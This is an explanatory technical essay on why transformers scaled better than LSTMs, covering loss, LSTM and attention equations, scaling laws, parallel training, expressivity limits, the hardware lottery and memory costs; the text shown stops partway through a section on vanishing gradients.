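# Why transformers scaled better than LSTMs, and what that implies for robot learning

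## Language models, LSTMs, transformers and scaling laws

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The best ones are neural networks, which compute those probabilities through many multiplications and additions. Training improves the predictions by adjusting the network's parameters, which are numbers used in these calculations. The network's architecture is its fixed plan of operations. Until about 2018, the leading architecture for language was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads text one step at a time and carries a running summary of what came before. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, relates the positions of a text to one another directly. Within about three years, it had become the dominant architecture for language.

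The usual explanation is that transformers "scale", meaning that they keep improving as their builders add data, parameters and computing power. Roboticists would now like to find a technique that does the same. The word "scale" covers several quite different advantages, and telling them apart requires a measure of error, some idea of what transformers and LSTMs compute, and the curves that relate error to those resources.

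### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "Thanks for all the", followed by "fish". Suppose a model gives "fish" a probability of 0.5, "help" 0.3, and the rest of its vocabulary a total of 0.2. If the next token is "fish", the model's cross-entropy loss at that position is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it is "help", the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave the true token, and is zero when that probability is 1.

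The loss of a whole text is the average over its tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which average 1.46. Older papers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the average loss. Here it is about 4.3, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens each time.

This kind of training needs no human labeling, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position. That is one reason language was a good domain for trying large networks.

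### The LSTM cell

A plain recurrent network summarizes the past in one vector, or list of numbers. At each step it computes $h_t = g(Uh_{t-1} + Wx_t)$, where $x_t$ is a vector for the current token, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous summary, $U$ and $W$ are grids of parameters, and $g$ is a function that squashes the result into a fixed range. Every step rewrites the entire summary, so early information tends to get lost.

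The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and protects it with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry (the symbol for this is ⊙). The simpler of the versions that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out has six lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
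o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The $W$, $R$ and $b$ are parameters, σ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh squashes it into −1 to 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each entry of the old cell state is kept. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes to the rest of the network. The fourth line computes the new content. The fifth is the key step, which adds a fraction of the new content to a fraction of the old cell state. The last line produces the hidden state $h_t$, which the network uses to make its prediction and as an input to the gates at the next step.

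If one entry of the cell holds 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new content is −0.4, the entry becomes 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6. When the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, the entry can remain almost unchanged for a long time, so *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) calls the cell state the "slow" memory and the hidden state the "fast" one. Together they form the network's state, which stays the same size however many tokens the network has read.

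Greff and colleagues tested eight variants of the LSTM cell on speech, handwriting and music in 5,400 training runs, and none significantly beat the standard cell. The forget gate and the final tanh mattered most. The results suggest that a poor choice of gates did not cause the LSTM's later trouble, but the evidence is modest because the networks were small and the tasks did not include language modeling.

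### Attention and the transformer block

Attention is an operation in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. In the version of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the network first multiplies each position's vector by three grids of parameters, which yields a query, a key and a value. The query of one position, compared with the key of another, gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The values hold the information that gets averaged. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is one line:

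$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ contains the score of every query against every key. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by $V$ gives a weighted average of the value vectors for each query. Suppose the text so far is "The dogs near the gate", and the query at "gate" scores 2 against "dogs", 1 against "gate" itself and 0 against "near" (ignoring the two articles). The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. "Dogs" gets two thirds of the weight in the average at the last position, which is useful if the next word is a verb that has to be plural.

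Attention divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, because scores between long vectors tend to be large. Large scores push softmax towards putting all its weight on one position. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this stalls training, because small changes to the parameters then barely change the output.

A single average blurs together information from different positions, so the original transformer ran eight attention operations, or heads, side by side, each with its own parameters and each on vectors of length 64. A language model also needs a mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity so that their weights become zero. Otherwise the network could use the token it is supposed to predict.

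A feed-forward layer follows attention and processes each position separately. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces negative entries with zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. For both attention and the feed-forward layer, the network adds the input back to the output (a residual connection) and rescales the sum to a standard range (normalization). Together these steps form one transformer block, and a model is a stack of blocks. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also adds a code for each position to the token vectors before the first block.

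Nothing in the block waits for the result of the previous position, whereas $h_t$ in an LSTM cannot exist before $h_{t-1}$ does.

### Coefficients and exponents

Training a network of N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and twice as many again to work out how the parameters should change. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws as N, D or C grew. The exact shape mattered little by comparison: at a fixed N they could vary the ratio of width to depth 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss. A common way to write such a law for compute is

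$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{a}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited resources because text is never fully predictable. The loss minus E, plotted against C with both axes logarithmic, is a straight line. The exponent *a* sets its slope, and the coefficient A sets its height.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's established method has a loss above the floor of $1/C^{0.1}$, where C is compute measured in multiples of the laboratory's smallest test run. One rival method has a better coefficient, $0.8/C^{0.1}$. Another has a worse coefficient but a better exponent, $1.1/C^{0.15}$.

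| Loss above the floor at compute C | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established method | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Better coefficient | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Better exponent | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The method with the better coefficient has a loss above the floor that is 20% lower than the established method's at every scale, so their lines run parallel. It always needs about nine times less compute to match the established method, and that factor is its compute-equivalent gain. The method with the better exponent needs nearly twice the established method's compute at first, but its gain grows with scale, reaching about 11 at C = 10,000 and about 53 at C = 1,000,000. Anyone who stopped testing at C = 100 would have wrongly picked the method with the better coefficient, because the method with the better exponent overtakes it only near C = 580.

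Compute does not determine the loss alone, because one can spend it on a bigger network or on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the two:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

(This A differs from the one above.) The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. The original fit to more than 400 models was slightly off because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

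Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In the corrected formula, its size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.13. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both of its terms are about 0.08. The formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

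With the best N and D for each budget, the two-variable law reduces to the compute formula with *a* = αβ/(α + β), about 0.18 on the corrected numbers. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.05 for compute, but the two figures are not comparable because they fitted a law with no floor E. As *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out, the two-variable form also takes more experimental work, because it needs good runs across a grid of sizes and token counts, not just the best run at each budget.

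Extrapolating any of these curves is risky. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed an artificial set of training runs and found two curves that fitted it almost equally well, both within 1% of the best possible fit. When the curves were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four sets of real runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure gave estimates that differed by factors of 14 to 146. So a claim that one architecture has the better exponent needs evidence from runs spanning a wide range of compute.

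### From the LSTM to GPT-3

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 with only input and output gates. Felix Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000. By the mid-2010s, LSTMs led in speech recognition, handwriting and translation, and Google was building very large ones.

LSTM language modeling probably peaked with *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016). On a standard dataset of about 0.8 billion words, the paper's best single LSTM cut the record perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0, a drop in loss from 3.94 to 3.40 per word. It had 1.04 billion parameters and took three weeks to train on 32 graphics processors (GPUs). The results show that LSTMs did improve with scale. Widening a one-layer LSTM from 512 to 2,048 units was enough to lower perplexity from 54.1 to 43.7, and the best models were the largest that would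 fit in a GPU's memory.

This result needs two qualifications. About 820 million of the billion parameters were in the output layer, which needs an entry for each of nearly 800,000 words, so the recurrent part was much smaller than the total. The collection's sentences are also shuffled, so a model could gain nothing from remembering the previous paragraph.

"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human translations. The paper's large transformer scored 28.4 on English to German, against 24.6 for Google's LSTM-based system at the same training compute. On English to French, the small transformer scored 38.1, below the LSTM system's 39.9, but used about a fortieth of the compute. The large transformer scored 41.8 with about a sixth of the LSTM system's compute.

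In 2018 OpenAI and Google built general language models from transformers. OpenAI's first GPT was a stack of 12 masked blocks that learned to predict the next token in some 7,000 unpublished books. After a little further training on each task, it set records on 9 of 12 language benchmarks. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues preferred the transformer because they expected it to handle long-range structure better than an LSTM. Google's BERT, which came after GPT, used the context on both sides of a word. Lecture slides from Princeton University list earlier LSTMs, from 2015 and 2018, that were also trained first on raw text and then on the task.

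OpenAI then mostly made the same thing bigger, as the figures in a set of lecture slides on *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* show:

| Model | Year | Blocks | Width | Context (tokens) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 12 | 768 | 512 | 117 million |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 1,024 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 2,048 | 175 billion |

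A transformer's parameter count depends almost entirely on its number of blocks and its width. Kaplan and colleagues give the count, excluding vocabulary embeddings, as 12 × blocks × width², which is 174 billion for GPT-3.

GPT-3 did not use its training compute efficiently. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated the optimum at about 20. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make the model larger, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this recommendation partly to the training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues had shrunk the parameter adjustments on the same schedule in every run, regardless of its length, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length. A comparison between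 architectures can be misleading for the same reason if the recipe suits one of them better.

The claim to test is that transformers won because they improved more with scale, not because their mathematics was more elegant. The history alone cannot settle this, since architecture, data and budgets all changed together, and nobody in 2020 had trained an LSTM anywhere near the size of GPT-3. "Improved more with scale" could also mean three different things. Transformers may have had a better exponent, so that their lead widened as compute increased. They may have had only a better coefficient, which would have kept the LSTM behind by a constant factor. Or the LSTM may have been nearly as good per operation, but its step-by-step training was too slow to perform enough operations in a reasonable time. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) names parallel training as one key reason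 for the transformer's rapid adoption. If it was the whole reason, a recurrent network redesigned to train in parallel should catch up.

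## Training in parallel, and what the transformer gave up for it

An LSTM trains slowly because of one kind of term in its equations. The forget gate, for instance, combines $W_f x_t$ with $R_f h_{t-1}$. The product $W_f x_t$ depends only on the input at position *t*, so a computer can calculate it for every position at once. But $R_f h_{t-1}$ needs the hidden state from the previous step, which needed the one before it, and so on back to the first token. The other two gates and the new content contain the same kind of term. Because σ and tanh distort the numbers at every step, algebra cannot merge a hundred steps into one formula that is quicker to evaluate. (Some later recurrent networks leave this distortion out of the recurrence for exactly that reason.)

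Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It runs through the same chain in reverse. A small change in the state at position *t* affects the loss through the prediction made there, and also through all the later states. In slightly different symbols from those of Danieli and colleagues, the total effect is

$$g_t = \ell_t + J_{t+1}^{T}\, g_{t+1}$$

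where $g_t$ is the effect of the state at *t* on the whole loss, $\ell_t$ is the part that goes through the prediction at *t* alone, and $J_{t+1}$ is a table of how strongly each entry of the next state responds to each entry of this one. The calculation starts at the last token and has to finish token *t* + 1 before it can do token *t*.

A transformer has no such chain during training. The whole text is already available, so each block computes the queries, keys and values for all positions in parallel, and a mask stops any position from using later tokens. The blocks themselves still run one after another. The parallelism across positions disappears when the model generates text, because it must produce each token before it can compute the next.

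### A text of 1,024 tokens

To train on a text of 1,024 tokens, an LSTM layer needs 1,024 steps forward and 1,024 back, and each step must wait for the one before it. A transformer block needs about nine such steps in each direction. In the forward pass, it computes the queries, keys and values, scores the queries against the keys, applies softmax, averages the values, merges the heads, adds and normalizes, expands each vector, shrinks it again, and adds and normalizes a second time.

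| Per layer, for one text | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps, forward | 1,024 | about 9 |
| Dependent steps, backward | 1,024 | about 9 |
| Multiplications, forward | 2.1 billion | 4.3 billion |

The transformer block does twice as many multiplications as the LSTM, but it is faster because it needs fewer sequential steps. If the text is twice as long, the LSTM needs 2,048 steps each way, while the transformer still needs nine, though each involves more computation.

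A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units, and it reaches full speed only when they can all work on one large matrix product, the multiplication of one table of numbers by another. At each LSTM step, the work that had to wait for the previous step is multiplying one vector of 512 numbers by the four *R* tables, which takes about a million multiplications. The GPU uses each of the roughly one million parameters in those tables once, then needs them all again for the next step. In a transformer block, the GPU multiplies the vectors of all 1,024 positions by a table of parameters in one product, so it uses each parameter it fetches for all 1,024 positions.

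The usual remedy is to train on many texts at once. With 64 texts, an LSTM uses each parameter 64 times per step. But the GPU has to store every text's states at every step for the backward pass, and Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits how many long texts can be batched together. The LSTM also still has to run the 1,024 steps in order. Danieli and colleagues later found a way to compute such chains of steps in parallel, and measured speedups of up to 665 times over a simple step-by-step version, which gives some idea of how much time running the steps in order can waste.

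### The comparison of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues made the comparison for *n* tokens and vectors of length *d*. They included convolutional layers, which combine each position with its neighbors in a window of *k* positions. The numbers in brackets are for *n* = 1,024, *d* = 512 and *k* = 3.

| Layer | Operations | Sequential steps | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n²d (537 million) | constant | constant |
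| Recurrent | nd² (268 million) | n (1,024) | n (1,024) |
| Convolutional | knd² (805 million) | constant | logₖ n (about 6) |

These are growth rates without constant factors, and the attention row leaves out the feed-forward layer and the products that make the queries, keys and values. Attention takes fewer operations than recurrence only when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions. For a 50-token sentence at width 512, the formulas give 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence. Sentences in translation were normally shorter than the vector width, but long documents given to a language model normally are not.

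As the last column shows, information from the first token passes through 1,023 updates to reach the last token in an LSTM, while attention moves it in one step. Vaswani and colleagues argued that short paths make distant connections easier to learn. If they are right, attention also gets more out of each operation, a benefit separate from speed.

Their translation results mix the two advantages. In the table, GNMT is Google's LSTM system, and the mixture of experts is an LSTM system that runs only part of its network for each token. The table gives compute in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

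| System | English–German BLEU | Cost | English–French BLEU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM) | 24.6 | 23 | 39.9 | 140 |
| Mixture of experts (LSTM) | 26.0 | 20 | 40.6 | 120 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 | 40.5 | 150 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the operation counts in their table by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each GPU's sustained speed. For the small transformer, 12 hours on eight GPUs at 9.5 trillion operations per second comes to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The rule C = 6ND gives only about 1.0 × 10¹⁸, for 65 million parameters and 100,000 batches of about 25,000 tokens in each language. (Each batch counts as 25,000 tokens, not 50,000, because each half of the network reads only one of the two languages.) The table therefore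 compares GPU time, including time when the GPUs were partly idle, and an LSTM probably leaves them idle more often.

Parallel training lets a laboratory do more operations per day. If an LSTM followed the same scaling law as a transformer, with the exponent of about 0.18 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, ten times as many operations would cut its loss above the floor by about a third. That could be decisive in practice. But parallelism cannot explain a lower loss after the same number of operations, which has to come from something else, such as the shorter paths.

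*Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) introduced ConvS2S, a translation system that had no recurrence and, like the transformer, trained in parallel. On English to German, it beat GNMT by about half a BLEU point with less than half the GPU time. The small transformer then beat ConvS2S by two points with a third of the GPU time, which suggests that parallelism wasn't the transformer's only advantage.

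The evidence is suggestive at best, though, because the systems also differed in their training recipes. When Vaswani and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly zeroes some numbers during training, their small transformer scored 1.2 BLEU lower on the development data. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9. Differences in recipe could account for a good part of a two-point gap.

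### What recurrent networks can compute

The easiest way to see what the transformer gave up is to compare what each network could compute with ideal parameters, whether or not training would find them. The best-known result favors recurrence. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network of 1,058 units can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and can therefore run any program.

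The proof stores an unlimited memory in the digits of a single number. The memory is a stack, a pile of symbols that a program can change only at the top, and two stacks are enough to imitate a Turing machine. The network represents a stack as a fraction *q*, with 0 for an empty one. It puts a 0 on top by computing *q*/4 + 1/4, and a 1 by computing *q*/4 + 3/4. Adding a 1 and then a 0 to an empty stack gives 3/4 and then 7/16. The network reads the top symbol by computing 4*q* − 2 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. For 7/16, the calculation gives −1/4, which becomes 0, the correct symbol. The network removes this 0 by computing 4*q* − 1, which gives back 3/4.

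Each added symbol takes up two more binary digits, so the proof needs unlimited precision. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, noted that an ordinary 32-bit number runs out of room after about 15 symbols. The proof also gives the network unlimited time to compute after reading its input, whereas a language model has to make a prediction after each token. Weiss and colleagues also thought training was unlikely to find such a carefully arranged solution. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about any trained LSTM.

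An LSTM with ordinary precision can still count. If the forget and input gates are both 1, each step adds the new content, which can be close to +1 or −1, to an entry of the cell state. Weiss and colleagues trained a ten-unit LSTM to recognize strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, using up to 100 of each, and it still worked at 256 of each. They also trained a GRU, a related but simpler network whose state must stay between −1 and 1, on the same task. It began accepting strings with one *b* too many at 39 *a*'s, well within the lengths it had trained on.

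### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

A transformer with 12 blocks does 12 rounds of processing whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length.

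Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length. This condition is looser than real transformers need, since they use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) proved the same limit for precision far beyond anything practical, so the result does not depend on the logarithmic bound.

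The consequence is clearest in what researchers call state tracking. Five objects, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5, and a text lists the swaps:

| Instruction | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Swap places 4 and 2 | C | D | E | B | A |

A recurrent network can hold the current arrangement in its state and update it after each instruction. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits of memory are enough. The same small update works for any number of swaps.

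A transformer has to work out the final arrangement from all the instructions in a fixed number of rounds. Some problems have a shortcut. For example, whether a light is on after many presses of a switch depends only on whether the number of presses is odd, so their order doesn't matter. Swaps do depend on order, since doing the first two in the opposite order gives E B A D C instead of C B E D A.

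With five or more objects, this problem is among the hardest in a complexity class called NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking task in that class can be converted into it. So no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

Despite this limit, a deep transformer could in principle handle long sequences of swaps. One can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. Each further round doubles the number of swaps covered. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their results concern sufficiently long inputs and do not rule out solving short ones.

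Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, tested what networks learn in practice. They gave networks sequences of rearrangements of five objects and asked for the combined result after each one. A simple recurrent network with one layer could learn the task for arbitrarily long sequences, while transformers needed more layers to stay above 90% accuracy as the sequences grew. Transformers also needed more layers on an easier problem that the theorem does not rule out, where the order still mattered but a circuit of fixed depth is known to exist. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether transformers are unable to represent that solution or just have trouble learning it.

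Tracking the variables in a program or the possessions of characters in a story can involve the same problem as following swaps. So can tracking the position in a chess game, if the moves give only the starting and ending squares. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses ten million games in this notation as a test. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so a network that gets the position wrong has failed to combine the moves correctly.

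One way around the limit is to let the transformer read its own output, a case the theorem does not cover. A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap and then reads it back does as many sequential steps as it needs. Today's models do something similar when they write out long reasoning before answering. However, they have to generate those tokens one at a time, so the work is sequential again when the model is in use.

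The other way is to change the architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal had speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. They called this the parallelism tradeoff. It now looks less strict, since *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recurrent networks with linear updates can both train in parallel and track state. The classical LSTM could track state but could not train in parallel.

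### Elegance, and what the designers said

Recurrent networks are formally stronger than transformers at state tracking, yet transformers won. This counts against the idea that they won through elegance, if elegance means computing more with less machinery. Transformers are stronger at copying and recalling long texts, because a recurrent state has a fixed size. Merrill and Sabharwal mention the possibility that the transformer's limits help it by leaving fewer bad solutions for training to find, but they say they have no evidence for this.

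Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing attention: the number of operations per layer, the amount of work that can run in parallel, and the path length between distant positions. They mentioned easier interpretation as a side benefit, but did not claim that the transformer was computationally more powerful. They also chose the formula for the attention scores partly to suit the hardware. An older method, which computed each score with a small neural network, took about as many operations in theory, but multiplying queries by keys was much faster and used less memory because it could use existing matrix-multiplication code.

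"Attention Is All You Need" called the transformer simple, and that simplicity could reasonably be called elegance. Systems such as GNMT already used attention to connect the two languages, and the transformer removed their recurrence. But ConvS2S had also removed recurrence, and simplicity was not enough to make it as successful.

The reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton made a more general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, programs based on massive search beat those built around human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go some 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge about words and the vocal tract, and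 computer vision largely dropped its hand-designed features. In each case, building in human knowledge helped for a while and then held progress back.

The essay mentions neither LSTMs nor transformers, and it only partly fits their rivalry. Both are general networks that learn from data, so this was not a contest between human knowledge and computation, although the LSTM arguably builds in a little more by assuming that text should be read in order. The rivalry better fits Sutton's demand that a method keep improving with more computation. Computation has become cheaper largely through chips that do more at the same time, and an LSTM has trouble using such chips. But Sutton judged all his examples in hindsight. A researcher in 2016 who took his advice would have looked for a general method that uses a lot of computation, and a very large LSTM would have qualified.

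### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that some methods win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at large matrix products. The field advanced quickly only after researchers adopted GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

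Once a method is widely used, new hardware can add to its advantage. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers build for methods that already have customers. Hooker cites capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialized for matrix products. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built around transformers could likewise hold back alternatives such as generating text by diffusion. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, however, that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for expected chips before those chips are common creates demand for them.

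Transformers partly won a hardware lottery, but the LSTM's problem depends less on the particular chip than that of capsule networks. Capsule networks used operations that the chips handled badly, and a different chip could handle them well. An LSTM step is mostly a matrix product, which GPUs handle well, but each step needs the result of the last one. That slows the LSTM down on any machine that gets its speed from parallel computation. The LSTM would have needed single processors to keep getting much faster. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

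### Merity's dissent

The lottery argument is stronger for software, and Stephen Merity, an independent researcher who had built some of the best LSTM language models, had already made it a year earlier. In *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), he imagines a history in which nobody published the transformer, and asks what researchers would have achieved if they had put the same effort into LSTMs. He complains that fast LSTM code was hard to write, and that nobody maintained well-tuned versions with now-standard features such as layer normalization. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a set of standard tasks for comparing the training speed of hardware, still included one recurrent network, GNMT, to represent that kind of model, although its translations were worse than the transformer's.

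Merity backed up his argument with an experiment on a single GPU in his apartment. He took a four-layer LSTM, added a feed-forward layer like the transformer's and one attention head, and trained it for about a day on 90 million characters of Wikipedia. He measured performance in bits per character, the average loss per character divided by 0.693.

| Model | Attention heads | Parameters | Bits per character |
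|---|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM without attention | 0 | 51 million | 1.330 |
| Mogrifier LSTM | 0 | 48 million | 1.146 |
| Merity's LSTM, one head | 1 | 52 million | 1.076 |
| Merity's LSTM, one head per layer | 4 | 54 million | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 160 | 41 million | 1.06 |
| Adaptive Transformer, 12 layers | 96 | 39 million | 1.02 |

This is an impressive result for one person and one GPU, and it shows that the gap at this size was small. It does not show whether the gap would have grown in larger models, because all these models have around 50 million parameters. Merity did not claim that it does. He wrote that a large number of attention heads is probably the best choice in many situations, and that the survival of LSTMs was as much an engineering question as a research one.

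*SHAQ* (2021), a follow-up study, notes that Merity gave little detail about how he arrived at his design. It reports a faster and more accurate variant that uses a quasi-recurrent layer, which Merity describes as basically a fast LSTM.

The table also contains evidence against the pure LSTM. Without attention, Merity's network was far behind, and adding a single head closed most of the gap to the transformers. The size of that jump is somewhat misleading, because he chose the settings for the version with four heads without tuning them for the others, and the Mogrifier LSTM did much better than 1.330 without attention. But the Mogrifier was still clearly behind his network with one head. That head could look directly at thousands of earlier characters, while an LSTM on its own has to carry everything it might need in its state.

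## Memory of earlier text: a fixed state or a growing record

Merity's single attention head gave his network a second kind of memory. An LSTM layer keeps only its state, the vectors $c_t$ and $h_t$, while an attention layer keeps a key and a value for every token so far. Because the mask stops later tokens from changing earlier ones, the network can compute each key and value once, store them, and reuse them for every later prediction. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text, whereas the LSTM's state has a fixed size.

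### How big the two memories are

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues compare memory sizes layer by layer, using the dimensions of models with about 7 billion parameters and two bytes per stored number. A full attention layer has 32 heads, each of which stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token, so each token adds 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers, or 16 KiB. After 32,768 tokens, the layer holds 268 million numbers, or 512 MiB. Their recurrent layer is a gated DeltaNet, a recent design that keeps a grid of numbers for each head instead of one vector. Its 30 grids of 96 × 192 hold 552,960 numbers, or about 1 MiB, however long the text is.

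| Memory of one layer after 32,768 tokens | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 268 million | 512 MiB |
| Attention with heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values | 67 million | 128 MiB |
| The same, keeping only the last 4,096 tokens | 8.4 million | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 553,000 | 1.05 MiB |
| Classical LSTM of the same width (4,096) | 8,192 | 0.016 MiB |

The last row, which is not in *Olmo Hybrid*, follows from the LSTM's two state vectors. Such an LSTM layer holds exactly as many numbers as full attention stores for a single token. The DeltaNet state is much larger, but full attention stores more after 68 tokens. A hypothetical model with 32 full-attention layers would need 16 GiB to store the keys and values for one text of this length, which is more memory than 7 billion parameters would take up. Designers reduce this memory use by letting heads share keys and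 values, or by dropping old tokens.

A small state is sometimes enough, as when seven bits were used to track the swaps of five objects. But a recurrent network has to learn which information to keep, and that is hard.

### Vanishing gradients

To learn to store something, a recurrent network needs a training signal that connects a bad prediction to the much earlier state that should have held the missing information. In the notation of the backward pass, the state at position *k* affects the prediction at position *t* through a product of one table per step:

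$$J_{k+1}^{T}\,J_{k+2}^{T}\cdots J_{t}^{T}\,\ell_t$$

If the state is a single number, each table is just a number too, and the signal shrinks or grows exponentially with distance:

| Factor per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 0.0000000007 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 13,781 | 190 million |

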